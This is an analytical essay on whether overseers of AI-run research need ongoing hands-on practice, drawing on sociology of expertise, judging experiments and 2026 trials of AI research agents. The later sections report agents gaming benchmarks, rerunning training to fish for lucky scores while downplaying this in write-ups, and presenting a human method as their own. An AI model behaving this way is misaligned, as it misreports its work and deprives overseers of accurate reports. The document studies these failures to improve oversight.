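Collins's answers scored nearly as high as the specialists', but his marking matters more for oversight. The gap between the specialists' and the astronomers' scores was 10 points when he marked them and 8 when the specialists did, so someone who had never done the research could tell good answers from weak ones about as well as practitioners could. The social scientists with no background could hardly tell the groups apart. These results come from one unusually dedicated man and a handful of markers, but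 they are still evidence that people can learn to judge through talk.

He also marked correct answers as wrong. One question was about why engineers might put a future detector underground. Collins was thinking mainly of the changing gravitational pull of the air as wind alters its density, an effect that a shallow underground site would reduce. That had been the accepted view a decade earlier, but physicists had since found the effect small and had begun to worry about ripples in the ground, which call for a much deeper site. Collins did not know their view had changed, and concluded that "the physicists were all wrong and I was right".

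### From passing as an expert to finding errors

Passing these tests does not show that Collins could find errors in new work. Specialists already knew what good answers looked like, and each question directed him to the point he had to address. An overseer reading a finished study has to work out for herself which points are in doubt.

A closer example is an argument Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, then director of the LIGO project, who was planning detectors with arms four kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already brought noise down to the required level, so the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which the large detectors would need to get more light into the instrument, and it had not. Barish agreed that the new arrangement could introduce new noise, but he expected a tedious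 technical problem and no fundamental obstacle.

Although he couldn't do the physics, Collins found an untested assumption in an argument that sounded decisive. Many overseers would be glad to do as well. But he was building on the criticisms of Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist, and couldn't work out for himself whether the extra noise would matter. When he later tried to derive some principles of data analysis on his own, he got into another dispute with the physicists. Collins and Evans call that attempt "futile and, perhaps, misguided".

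Collins also thought that the decision about LIGO's noise should stay with the scientists, who had to take responsibility for it, whereas nothing depended on what he believed. But if an overseer approves a flawed method, the company may train its next model with it. Interactional expertise therefore seems enough for asking sharp questions, but it may not be enough for settling a disputed answer.

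### Tacit knowledge in AI research

Bisht and colleagues argue that AI systems for science lack much of the knowledge that laser builders passed on in person. The systems learn largely from published papers, which omit most failed attempts and many of the small adjustments that made a method work. People therefore need tacit knowledge to assess what the AI proposes. For example, a battery researcher who sees a prediction of high conductivity will ask whether the simulation's assumptions produced it, and whether anyone could make the material. Junior researchers who delegate their work to AI may never acquire this tacit knowledge.

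Their paper is about the natural sciences, where a single test can take months. They accept that AI can work more independently in mathematics, where a proof assistant checks a proof within seconds. Alignment research falls somewhere between the two. Most of its experiments run on computers, so software can log every step, including the equivalent of where somebody put the capacitor, and a company can keep every failed run.

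Bisht and colleagues also report a result that counts against the claim that knowledge of failure comes only from doing. One group trained a model on a laboratory's unpublished failed experiments, and the model beat experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new vanadium selenite compounds. So a learner can get at least some of this knowledge from records. But people had to run the failed experiments first, and the task was narrow, with a clear outcome.

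In *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?*, Salatino, Scherp and colleagues (2026) also worry that researchers who only curate AI output may stop noticing technical errors. However, they call their position intentionally exaggerated and present no measurements of this effect.

Wentworth (2023) applies the argument to alignment in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* He recalls a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another and some in green ink. He argues that people who hand alignment to an AI would be in the client's position, and that the best remedy is for them to learn more about alignment themselves. He thinks even partial understanding would help.

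In a discussion with Wentworth, another alignment researcher rejected his suggestion that people who favour automation are avoiding the hard problems. This researcher thought people should do alignment research directly now, partly or even mostly to be in a better position to automate it later. This is a good reason to get experience before handing the work over, but it doesn't show whether anyone has to keep practising afterwards.

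### Having done the work once

A former researcher already has tacit knowledge, so the case for continued practice depends on how well that knowledge lasts. Collins's case shows what went out of date when someone who understood a field well saw less of it. He never did the physics himself, though, so his decline doesn't show how quickly a retired practitioner loses judgement.

Collins could fill most of his technical gaps with a few emails or a short conversation. He found it much harder to keep track of whom to trust. In the first two days after LIGO picked up its first gravitational wave in September 2015, he saved emails from 45 people and roughly knew only 20 of them. A few years earlier, he estimated, he would have known about 40. He often couldn't tell how seriously to take a comment because he didn't know the person making it.

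Expertise can go out of date in this way even in people who once did the work themselves. Collins and Evans give the example of Peter Duesberg and the Nobel laureate Kary Mullis, whose scientific expertise they consider outdated. Duesberg's and Mullis's views contributed to the South African president Thabo Mbeki's decision not to distribute antiretroviral drugs to pregnant women.

Hands-on practice would not necessarily have helped Collins either. He was wrong about underground detectors because he had missed a change in what physicists believed, and ten more years of calculating the effects of wind would only have made him more confident in his wrong answer. A former researcher who discusses current work every day may well judge it better than one who spends every Friday repeating experiments from early in her career.

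### Learning from AI instead of from people

Collins and Evans suggest that interactional expertise withers or becomes distorted without contact with people who do the work, although they say this still needs testing. If they are right, overseers can stop doing research only as long as others continue. Once the last human practitioners retired, as has happened in some weapons and rocket programmes, the overseers' own understanding would begin to decay.

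AI agents might be able to take the practitioners' place. They run the experiments, answer questions at any hour, and keep logs that overseers can inspect. They may also have more tacit knowledge than critics allow. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) notes that current training captures some of it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists tacit laboratory knowledge among the things people are still better at, but calls this a present tendency, not a permanent boundary. Collins needed a decade of conferences to become fluent, but an overseer who can question an agent might need much less time.

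The laser study gives some reasons for doubt. The experts who insisted on precise electrodes were sincere but wrong, and an agent may be equally unable to say which part of its method matters. Other scientists kept their secrets by answering every question truthfully but volunteering nothing, since visitors did not know what to ask. An overseer who questions an agent could likewise get truthful answers and miss what the agent leaves out, whether or not the agent intends the omission.

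Some judgements never reach the written record from which AI systems mostly learn. In 1996 Weber published a paper linking his old detections to bursts of gamma rays. When Collins asked physicists about it, he discovered that he was the only one who had read it, because Weber had lost all credibility with them. The paper looks perfectly respectable, and in 2015 it still passed the automated screening of a major preprint server. (Ignoring a paper because of its author is not the same as finding the error in it, of course, and a community can be unfair.)

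Human practitioners also disagree with one another, and Collins got his best question from a dissenter. AI systems may disagree less. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four companies for new hypotheses based on published papers. For a set of materials-science papers, taking one hypothesis from each of ten models, instead of ten from one model, raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from 2.9 to 3.6. Models might differ more when they look for faults than when they propose ideas, but consulting several is a weak substitute for consulting people who disagree.

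An overseer who learned the field entirely from AI agents would also learn their mistakes, and would then rely on those mistakes when judging the agents' work. She can learn a great deal from talking to agents, including how a new method works, but she needs evidence or advice from another source to find out whether they share a false belief.

### When AI moves to new methods

Opponents of practice regimes can object that practice preserves outdated methods. If agents move to techniques that no person has ever used, overseers who keep practising the old ones will be training for work that is no longer done.

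The 2015 test gives this objection some support, because skill at one kind of physics was a poor predictor of skill at judging another. The astronomers and astrophysicists were practising scientists who worked alongside the gravitational-wave physicists, yet they scored 19 out of 32, only two points above the social scientists. Collins later asked two physicists from another university to do the marking. One gave the specialists 25 points and the astronomers 18, but the other gave them 19 and 18, which is close to random.

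The alignment researcher who disagreed with Wentworth accepted a version of this worry, saying that future research might need such different skills that today's best researchers could not assess it. Wentworth thinks expertise counts only if it includes an understanding of how to align systems much smarter than people, and he expects many present techniques to fail on such systems. The warning by Bowkis and colleagues that AI agents will make errors unlike human ones also supports the worry, because an overseer may face errors she has never made herself.

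Supporters of practice can reply that research also teaches habits that outlast any one technique. Bisht and colleagues describe the habit of asking, even when a result is welcome, what the evidence would look like if the hypothesis were wrong. They say scientists learn this through years of training and current AI agents do not do it reliably. In one evaluation of more than 25,000 agent runs, the agents ignored evidence in 68% of cases and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. An overseer with this habit could catch some of these failures even if the method were new to her. Collins's test also gives a hint of such transfer, since the best of the astronomers said the questions about noise had made some sense because he or she also worked in an experimental field.

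Both sides have a point, and together they suggest that what people practise matters more than how long they practise. An overseer could rebuild a small version of one of the agents' recent results by hand and try to make it fail. That would exercise the old habits on current methods. If Collins and Evans are right, not every overseer has to do this, as long as the others talk regularly with those who do.

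This works only for methods that a person can carry out at some scale. If agents come to rely on a method that no human can use even on a small scale, no one can learn from practice how it fails, and there will be no human practitioners to ask.

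## Experiments comparing practitioners with people who only judge

Collins marked physics answers about as well as the physicists did, but he was only one person. Other researchers have tested how well groups of people judge work or performances, and the results differ a lot by task. Professional basketball players and research mathematicians clearly beat non-practitioners at some kinds of judging. But AI researchers did no better than chance at predicting which of two research ideas would work better.

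### Practice, talent and exposure

Suppose a laboratory finds that overseers who still run experiments catch 70% of planted errors, while those who have stopped catch 50%. Practice could explain the gap, but so could ability, if the most able people are the ones who keep doing research. People who run experiments also look at a lot of results, so they may catch more errors because they have seen more of them.

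An experimenter can control for talent by randomly choosing who practises. To control for exposure, she must also have the other group spend as many hours looking at comparable work. Most of the experiments compare people who already differed, so talent or exposure may explain part of their results.

Comparing active practitioners with people who have never practised also can't show whether people must keep practising to judge well. Finding out would require testing a group of former practitioners, which hardly anyone has done.

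### Free throws and gymnastics

In *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players*, Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues (2008) tried to account for how much time players and watchers spent on the sport. They tested ten players from the Italian professional league, ten expert watchers (five coaches and five sports journalists) and ten students who had never played. The players trained for about 7 hours a week, and the watchers spent about 8 hours watching basketball.

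Everyone saw films of free throws, half of which went in. Each film stopped at one of ten points, some before the ball had left the shooter's hand. Each participant answered "in", "out" or "I don't know" 120 times.

| Group | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Share correct when they gave an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 67% | 4% | 30% | 95% |
| Expert watchers | 44% | 17% | 39% | 72% |
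| Novices | 40% | 10% | 49% | 80% |

The watchers got hardly more answers right than the novices. But they seem to have been more willing to answer early, while novices mostly waited until they could see the ball in flight. Years of watching apparently made the coaches and journalists more confident without making them much more accurate. Reading thousands of AI-written reports could have the same effect on an overseer.

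This experiment mainly tests current practice, but it also gives a hint about past practice, because the coaches had once played and had stopped 9.4 years earlier on average. If they had still judged as well as the professionals, the journalists would have had to score only 21%, about half the novices' score, to bring the watchers' average down to 44%. So the coaches probably judged worse than the active players. This may not be because they had stopped playing, since they may never have been as good, and the watchers were also about nine years older than the players on average.

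Talent could explain some of the players' lead, since a professional league selects unusual people. Aglioti and colleagues cite a learning experiment whose result is harder to explain by talent. People who learned to perform a new movement became better at recognising it by sight, even if they had no visual feedback while practising, so their improvement can't have come from watching.

It is less clear that this applies to research, because the players may judge a shot partly by simulating it in their own bodies, and nobody judges a training dataset that way. Aglioti and colleagues found evidence of this simulation in a second experiment, where they stimulated participants' brains with magnetic pulses and measured the response in their muscles. When the film stopped as the ball left the shooter's fingers, the players' hand muscles responded more strongly to shots that were going to miss than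 to shots that were going in. Neither the watchers nor the novices showed this difference.

*The Effect of Judgement Bias on Cue Utilization for Shot Prediction* reports that in some later studies, players beat novices only at predicting successful shots, which suggests that players lean towards answering "in". That bias cannot explain the 2008 result, because half of those shots missed and the players gave wrong answers only 4% of the time. The later findings still matter for oversight, because an overseer has to catch failures. In one of these studies, players were worse than novices at predicting their own missed shots, so practice may not help people much when they judge their own work.

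Two tests compared gymnastics judges who could perform a skill with judges who could not. In the first, 58 judges rated film of 31 gymnasts performing a skill on the balance beam, and those who could perform it themselves judged it better. A later test with 35 judges and 21 gymnasts on the vault found no such difference, although judges with a higher licence did better than those with a lower one. These conflicting results bear most closely on the claim about current practice, because both tests concern the ability to perform a skill. Neither test rules out talent as an explanation, since judges who can perform a difficult skill on the beam have probably always been better gymnasts.

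### Deciding whether a proof is valid

Checking a proof is much closer to what overseers do. Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, asked eight undergraduates to prove that if *n*² is divisible by 3, then *n* is too, and two succeeded. All eight then judged four arguments that earlier students had submitted as proofs of the same theorem. Only one of the four was sound.

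One of the faulty arguments proved the converse of the theorem, by assuming that *n* is a multiple of 3 and showing that *n*² is too. The only two students who correctly identified this mistake were the two who had proved the theorem themselves. Among the experiments on proofs and research, this is the most direct sign that a person's current ability to do a piece of work helps them check someone else's attempt at it.

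This evidence is only suggestive, because there were just eight students and the two may have been the best at mathematics. One of them was also taking a course in number theory. Her own attempt at a proof also misled her. She had made a false start before finding her proof, and she then thought she saw the same mistake in another of the arguments, which had actually gone wrong in a different way.

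The students also improved a great deal without proving anything more. They judged 15 of 32 correctly on first reading. They then reread the arguments while the interviewer, who was also their teacher, asked what they thought of particular steps, and they finished with 26 correct. Part of the gain came from a rule change, because they could no longer answer "unsure", as they had nine times at first. Guessing on those nine would have given them about 19 or 20 correct at the start, so the rule change explains less than half of the gain. Good questions and a second reading can evidently improve people's checking a lot.

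In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) gave the same four arguments and two others to 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year students. Three of the six arguments contain clear mistakes, and mathematicians can reasonably disagree about the other three.

| Argument | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Students who accepted it (of 18) |
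|---|---|---|
| Clear mistake: muddled cases | 0 | 9 |
| Clear mistake: proves the converse | 0 | 11 |
| Clear mistake: false claim about primes | 0 | 8 |
| Disputed: proof by contradiction | 7 | 11 |
| Disputed: leaves a large gap | 5 | 4 |
| Disputed: integral of 1/*x* | 6 | 11 |

The mathematicians caught all of the clear mistakes, and the students caught 48% of them. For example, the argument about primes relies on the claim that every number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. This is false for 9, whose only prime factor is 3. Every mathematician rejected this argument, but almost half of the students accepted it.

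Selden and Selden regard the disputed proof by contradiction as sound, but five of the 12 mathematicians rejected it. If it is sound, the mathematicians' false-alarm rate was 42%, slightly worse than the students' 39%. The mathematicians may have disagreed about how much a proof can leave unstated, rather than missed something. One of them thought the argument about the integral was probably valid but had many assumptions "hidden under the hood". Overseers who can all do research may similarly disagree about whether a result is ready to use.

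This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of current or past practice. The mathematicians were also better trained than the students, had read far more proofs and were presumably more talented, and no former researchers took part. Eye-tracking showed that the mathematicians moved their eyes between lines about 50% more often than the students, mostly between neighbouring lines, as if checking that each line followed from the one before. The students spent a larger share of their time on the formulae.

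People might be able to learn such a habit without spending years finding proofs. Inglis and Alcock cite a short training course that taught students to explain a text to themselves as they read, which raised their comprehension scores by 30%. The students weren't checking proofs, but the result suggests that training people directly in checking is worth trying.

### Rating ideas before and after someone tries them

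Overseers also have to choose which research to pursue, and practitioners look much less impressive at this. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) started with 43 research ideas about language models that expert reviewers had already rated, 19 written by human experts and 24 generated by an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They randomly assigned each idea to one of 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying it out and writing a short paper. Another 58 reviewers then rated the finished projects without knowing where the ideas had come from.

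Before anyone had tried the ideas, reviewers gave the AI's ideas an average of 6.0 out of 10 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 4.8. After the ideas had been tried, the AI's ideas averaged 4.1 for effectiveness and the human ideas still averaged 4.8. The human ideas' final lead may be due to chance, since there were only 43 projects, but scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure that both sets of reviewers used.

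The early ratings were also poor predictors of how individual ideas would be rated later. The correlation between effectiveness ratings before and after the experiments was 0.17 for the AI's ideas and 0.02 for the human ones, where 1 would mean the ratings lined up perfectly and 0 would mean they were unrelated. For excitement about the AI's ideas it was −0.32, so proposals rated more exciting tended, if anything, to become papers rated less exciting. These estimates are rough. With 24 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54, and disagreement between the two panels of reviewers would push the figures towards zero.

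The study does not test whether current or past practice makes people better judges, because the reviewers who gave the lower scores had not run the experiments. They had read a paper and looked at the code, for 52.5 minutes on average. Supporters of practice could still point out that people discovered the ideas' weaknesses by carrying them out. For instance, one AI proposal relied on a dataset that does not exist, and the researcher who took on the project had to drop it. The study does suggest that someone, or some AI agent, should try an idea before an overseer puts much weight on her opinion of it.

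### Predicting which idea will work

Si and colleagues compared reviewers' opinions with those of other reviewers. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) used measured results instead. Wen and colleagues collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules, and recorded which idea scored better on most of the tests in the paper. They then wrote descriptions of the ideas that left out the results.

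Twenty-five researchers in language processing, in groups of five, made predictions on 45 of these pairs. Alignment was one of the five topics. The researchers had written 18.6 papers on average, and 68% of them had published on the topic they were judging. The groups' majority votes were right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%).

Wen and colleagues also picked out the most accurate researcher on each topic, and together these five reached 60%. That sounds like evidence that some people have good research taste, but it is what luck would produce. If five people guess independently on nine pairs, which was the average number per topic, the best of them will get about 69% right on average. (The researchers' answers overlapped somewhat, so the right figure for comparison is a bit lower.)

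The experiment included no non-practitioners, so it does not directly test the effect of current or past practice. This omission matters less than usual because, if active researchers do no better than chance, someone who has given up research has no advantage to lose on this task.

There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each prediction, working from a written summary, whereas real overseers can spend longer and ask for a small trial first. Wen and colleagues also describe the 45 pairs as a challenging subset, and with so few pairs, a group whose true accuracy was 60% could easily have scored 49%.

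A version of the AI model GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues trained on 6,000 earlier pairs did better. Combined with a tool that looks up papers, it got 64.4% of the 45 pairs right and 77% of the full set of 1,585. Before training, it scored about 52% on the full set. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies the same approach to much smaller models. The trained GPT-4.1 had never run an experiment and learned from records of other people's results, so at least this part of research taste doesn't require doing the research oneself. Unlike the trained model, the human researchers also tended to overrate ideas with complicated mathematics.

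### Planted errors in medical papers

Peer review is probably the closest everyday equivalent to overseeing AI research. Schroter and colleagues (2008) put nine major and five minor errors into each of three medical papers and invited more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, to review them. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper and found, on average, 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, or about 30%.

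Medical journals mostly choose reviewers who know the field, so many of these reviewers had presumably done research themselves. Schroter and colleagues' figures do not separate active researchers, former researchers and people who had never done research, so they can't be used to tell whether current or past practice helps. Unlike the coin-toss result, they are compatible with practice mattering a great deal, because reviewers without research experience might have found one error instead of three. They do rule out the idea that expertise makes a single reviewer reliable. Seven reviewers together would find over 90% of the errors if they missed errors independently, but they probably tend to miss the same ones.

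Training in reviewing has not helped much either. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combines four randomised trials, with 616 reviewers in total, of workshops, self-teaching, mentoring and feedback from editors. Training had no clear effect on the quality of reviews, although the trials' results differed and the combined estimate is very uncertain.

A checklist seems more promising. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, junior researchers used an online tool to check 119 reports of medical trials for missing or unclear information. They detected inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process did. People evidently don't need long experience to find faults that someone has already listed. But the tool only checks whether a report is clear and complete, and such a report can still draw the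 wrong conclusion.

### Which kinds of judging practice might improve

The strongest results for practitioners come from tasks where someone who knows how to look can already see the fault, such as a bad release in a shooter's fingers or a false step in a written argument. But a researcher predicting the outcome of an experiment has to answer before the decisive information exists.

Feedback may matter just as much. A basketball player sees within seconds whether a shot went in, thousands of times a year. A full-time researcher who spends 103 hours on each idea could try only about 19 a year, while GPT-4.1 learned from 6,000 comparisons. Doing research by hand may therefore be a very slow way to learn which ideas work. An overseer who wants to get better at choosing ideas might gain more by predicting the results of her agents' experiments and then checking her predictions.

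This evidence suggests that regular practice is more likely to help overseers find errors than to help them choose projects. That is somewhat surprising, since research taste seems like something that comes only from experience. Experience may still help people choose between whole research directions or recognise a question that isn't worth asking, but none of these experiments tested that.

The size of the benefit is harder to guess. The basketball players had played for 12 years and the mathematicians were in the middle of research careers, while their comparison groups included people with almost no experience. A company that introduced regular practice would be giving perhaps a day a week of research to overseers who mostly know how to do it already. Even if practice explains all of the players' and mathematicians' advantage, an extra day a week might add very little for an experienced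 researcher. In these experiments, only the five retired players among the coaches were in a position like that of an overseer who has stopped doing research.

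## Trials of judging AI safety research

In 2026 several groups tested how well people and models judge AI safety research or closely related AI research. Their trials give some idea of how well active researchers judge proposals and what people notice when an AI's work is flawed. None of the trials included people who had given up research, so they can't directly settle whether overseers must keep practising.

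### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can tell which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The test was built from 93 proposals that staff at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had written for a four-month fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 read each proposal and worked out questions that might have led to it. One question was what research would help when a company's defences score well on tests but new attacks still get through. After some questions were cut and others added by hand, there were 45, and Opus 4.6 wrote three new proposals for each.

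Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals. Four of them read each set of three, scored every proposal from 1 to 5, and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about six minutes per proposal for judging alone and four for discussion.

Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion. Random choices would agree half the time.

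| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, active safety researchers agreed with one another hardly more often than they would have by chance. Discussion did not raise agreement overall, only among the judgements that researchers felt sure of. That increase, from 59% to 68%, could be luck, because the 68% is based on 65 comparisons. Still, a researcher who remains confident after hearing a colleague's objections is probably more worth listening to than one who has heard none.

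Recordings of the discussions help explain why people disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, in 17% one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one of them didn't know of relevant earlier work. Running experiments themselves might well make people's expectations about techniques more accurate, but it won't stop them from misreading proposals.

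For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs. That left 92 pairs, and other researchers' scores agreed with the chosen answers 77% of the time. A more common measure, which requires a second researcher to have scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 pairs. Because the pairs were selected for being clear, an overseer judging ordinary proposals should expect less agreement.

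The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference on 60% of the pairs, and the weakest on about 41%. With 92 pairs, guessing would score between roughly 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even Fable 5 is barely distinguishable from guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% with longer reasoning. The models overrated proposals that answered the question closely, despite instructions not to. On pairs drawn from different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%.

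Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though both are among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, a score somewhat below 50% does not necessarily mean that a model's preferences are the opposite of the researchers'.

### Agreement with experts and being right

Nobody carried out the proposals in *TASTE*, so the benchmark records which project researchers preferred and not which one would have taught them more. Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that each researcher finds it with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

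*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Agreement of 77% then corresponds to a *p* of about 87%, which would be impressive. But the researchers came from one training fellowship and one research centre, so they may share ideas about what a good project looks like. If they do, they could agree 77% of the time but be right only half the time.

By the formula, researchers who each find the right answer 62% of the time would agree on only 53% of pairs, so the poor agreement among the trial's researchers before discussion doesn't prove that they were guessing.

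A model's score is ambiguous in the same way, because a model that judged proposals better than the researchers would lose marks wherever the researchers were wrong. This could happen in practice, since active researchers did no better than chance when Wen and colleagues asked them to predict which of two ideas had worked.

### When experiments give quick answers

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scored models on what their experiments achieved. It defines research taste as picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, but tested only the last two. Each of its eight tasks sets a fixed problem, such as choosing training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. The person or model under test describes an experiment in words, a separate AI agent writes and runs the code, and the results guide the next experiment. Everyone gets the same coding agent and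 up to 40 hours on one processor, so programming skill makes little difference.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, paid them to read up on the field beforehand, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. They then measured how much computing time each side needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's hours ÷ model's hours

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so a task that took the expert 40 hours would typically take the model about 17. Each attempt also cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The estimate is based on only eight tasks, so the true multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37.

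Two differences between the tests may explain why models beat experts on *TasteVal* but barely beat a coin flip on *TASTE*. In *TasteVal*, a model that tries a poor idea loses a few hours of computing but learns something from the result. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick, easily verified results. A judge in *TASTE*, however, has to choose before anyone has tried anything. The scoring also differs, since *TasteVal* uses a measured result and *TASTE* uses agreement with people. A model could therefore be poor at guessing what safety researchers like and still be very good at working through a sequence of experiments.

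A third trial fits this explanation. Kanke (2026), in *RTASTE*, gave six models, including Opus 5.5, seven recent papers on language processing. The models proposed small follow-up experiments in sets of five and ranked them before anyone ran them. Other agents then attempted all 415, and AI auditors judged 194 to be sound, valuable and new. The models' first choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks did, but Kanke found no evidence that they beat simply taking whichever experiment the model had written first. The models had plenty of worthwhile ideas, then, but were not much good at choosing among them without results. (Since the auditors were models too, this is partly a measure of agreement among AIs.)

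An overseer should let agents try several cheap experiments when the results can settle the question. When they can't, her own judgement matters more, and *TASTE* suggests she should also ask colleagues for their opinions.

### Using benchmarks as the judge

Some alignment research can already be checked largely by scores. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes Claude agents working on ten problems in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules). Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again.

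Each problem had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method had closed. They then took the geometric mean of these shares, which made it hard to win by doing well on one narrow test. An agent that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, compared with 53% under an ordinary average. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

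The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the measure of success). On all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that the agents had never seen. This check is useful because the agents tried 44 to 221 methods per problem, and some would have scored well by luck.

Chen and colleagues then collected ideas for seven of the ten problems from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had published on at least one of the problems. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best methods beat the human ideas after an average of six hours of trial and error. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

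The human researchers never saw a score, though, and couldn't revise anything. They had one attempt against dozens, so the comparison is weak evidence of who has better judgement. It does suggest that when a trustworthy score exists, many attempts with feedback are more useful than one expert's considered opinion, and that choosing the best attempt doesn't require human research skill.

People still had to choose and validate the benchmarks and decide what counted as cheating. Monitoring found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs. Some agents built training data that imitated the benchmark, and some resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. People also have to judge whether a good score on a deception benchmark means that a model is honest in general. These methods are hard to apply to what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, which has no benchmark.

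### What human checkers noticed

Agents did badly in two trials of less tightly scored research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took research questions from two conference submissions that were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when data in a table differ from what a model has learned to expect. Agents had six days and $3,000 of model use per question to produce a paper. People who had written the original papers then reviewed the results.

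Both reviewers rejected the agents' papers, with one paper scoring 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering without help but had dropped their most ambitious ideas within the first ten hours, after small, weak tests. In the project on tables, the agent tried several signals that didn't work and concluded that no working signal existed. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap, a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

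*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a trial in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new training method, giving each model 3,000 hours of processor time. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol's method appeared to achieve 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

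Their write-ups gave a better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, and picking the best of such runs can make a useless method look good by chance. If the method scores 50 on average and runs typically differ from that by one point, the best of ten will score about 51.5. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

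The faults that checkers found in these projects called for different kinds of knowledge:

| What the checkers noticed | Project | What they needed to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| A few failed signals became proof that none exists | Tables | Careful reasoning |
| The main personality traits looked hand-picked | Personas | Awareness that the choice of data can drive a result |
| The work added little to earlier papers | Tables | Knowledge of the literature |
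| Repeated runs had inflated the score | Training method | The logs and some statistics |
| The method made training slower | Training method | The habit of asking what a gain costs |
| The write-up presented old methods as new | Training method | Knowledge of the literature, or the model's recorded reasoning |

A well-read person who had never run an experiment could probably find most of these, given time and access to the logs. Someone with research experience may suspect them sooner. For example, a researcher who has been fooled by a lucky training run will probably ask how many runs there were, although someone with a good checklist will probably ask that too.

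Experience seems to matter more for judging how serious a fault is than for noticing it. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' AI reviewers noticed many of the same problems as the human reviewers. One wrote that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage", which was also Nguyen's objection. But the AI reviewers listed such points among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The human reviewers recognised which faults were fatal.

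Those reviewers had an unusual advantage because they had spent months on the same questions and could see that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. This knowledge came from working on these particular questions, and no practice regime can give overseers months of prior work on every project. The reviewers may also have been biased, since they knew that an AI had written the papers and their earlier work may have led them to prefer their own approach.

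Neither study had people without research experience check the same work, so neither shows how much the checkers' experience contributed. It would be fairly cheap to ask active researchers, former researchers and well-read outsiders to review the same agent-written papers, then compare how well each group finds the serious faults and ranks them.

Overseers should insist on seeing the logs. Owen and Bye found that one newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had based its submission on the human method without mentioning it. Astra's training data probably included the original paper, and its logs showed it searching the code for the method's name. An overseer with only the write-up would have had to recognise the method herself.

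### Whether automated checkers could do it instead

The AI reviewers inside the agents' papers never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of self-review. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have the same record as one with good judgement.

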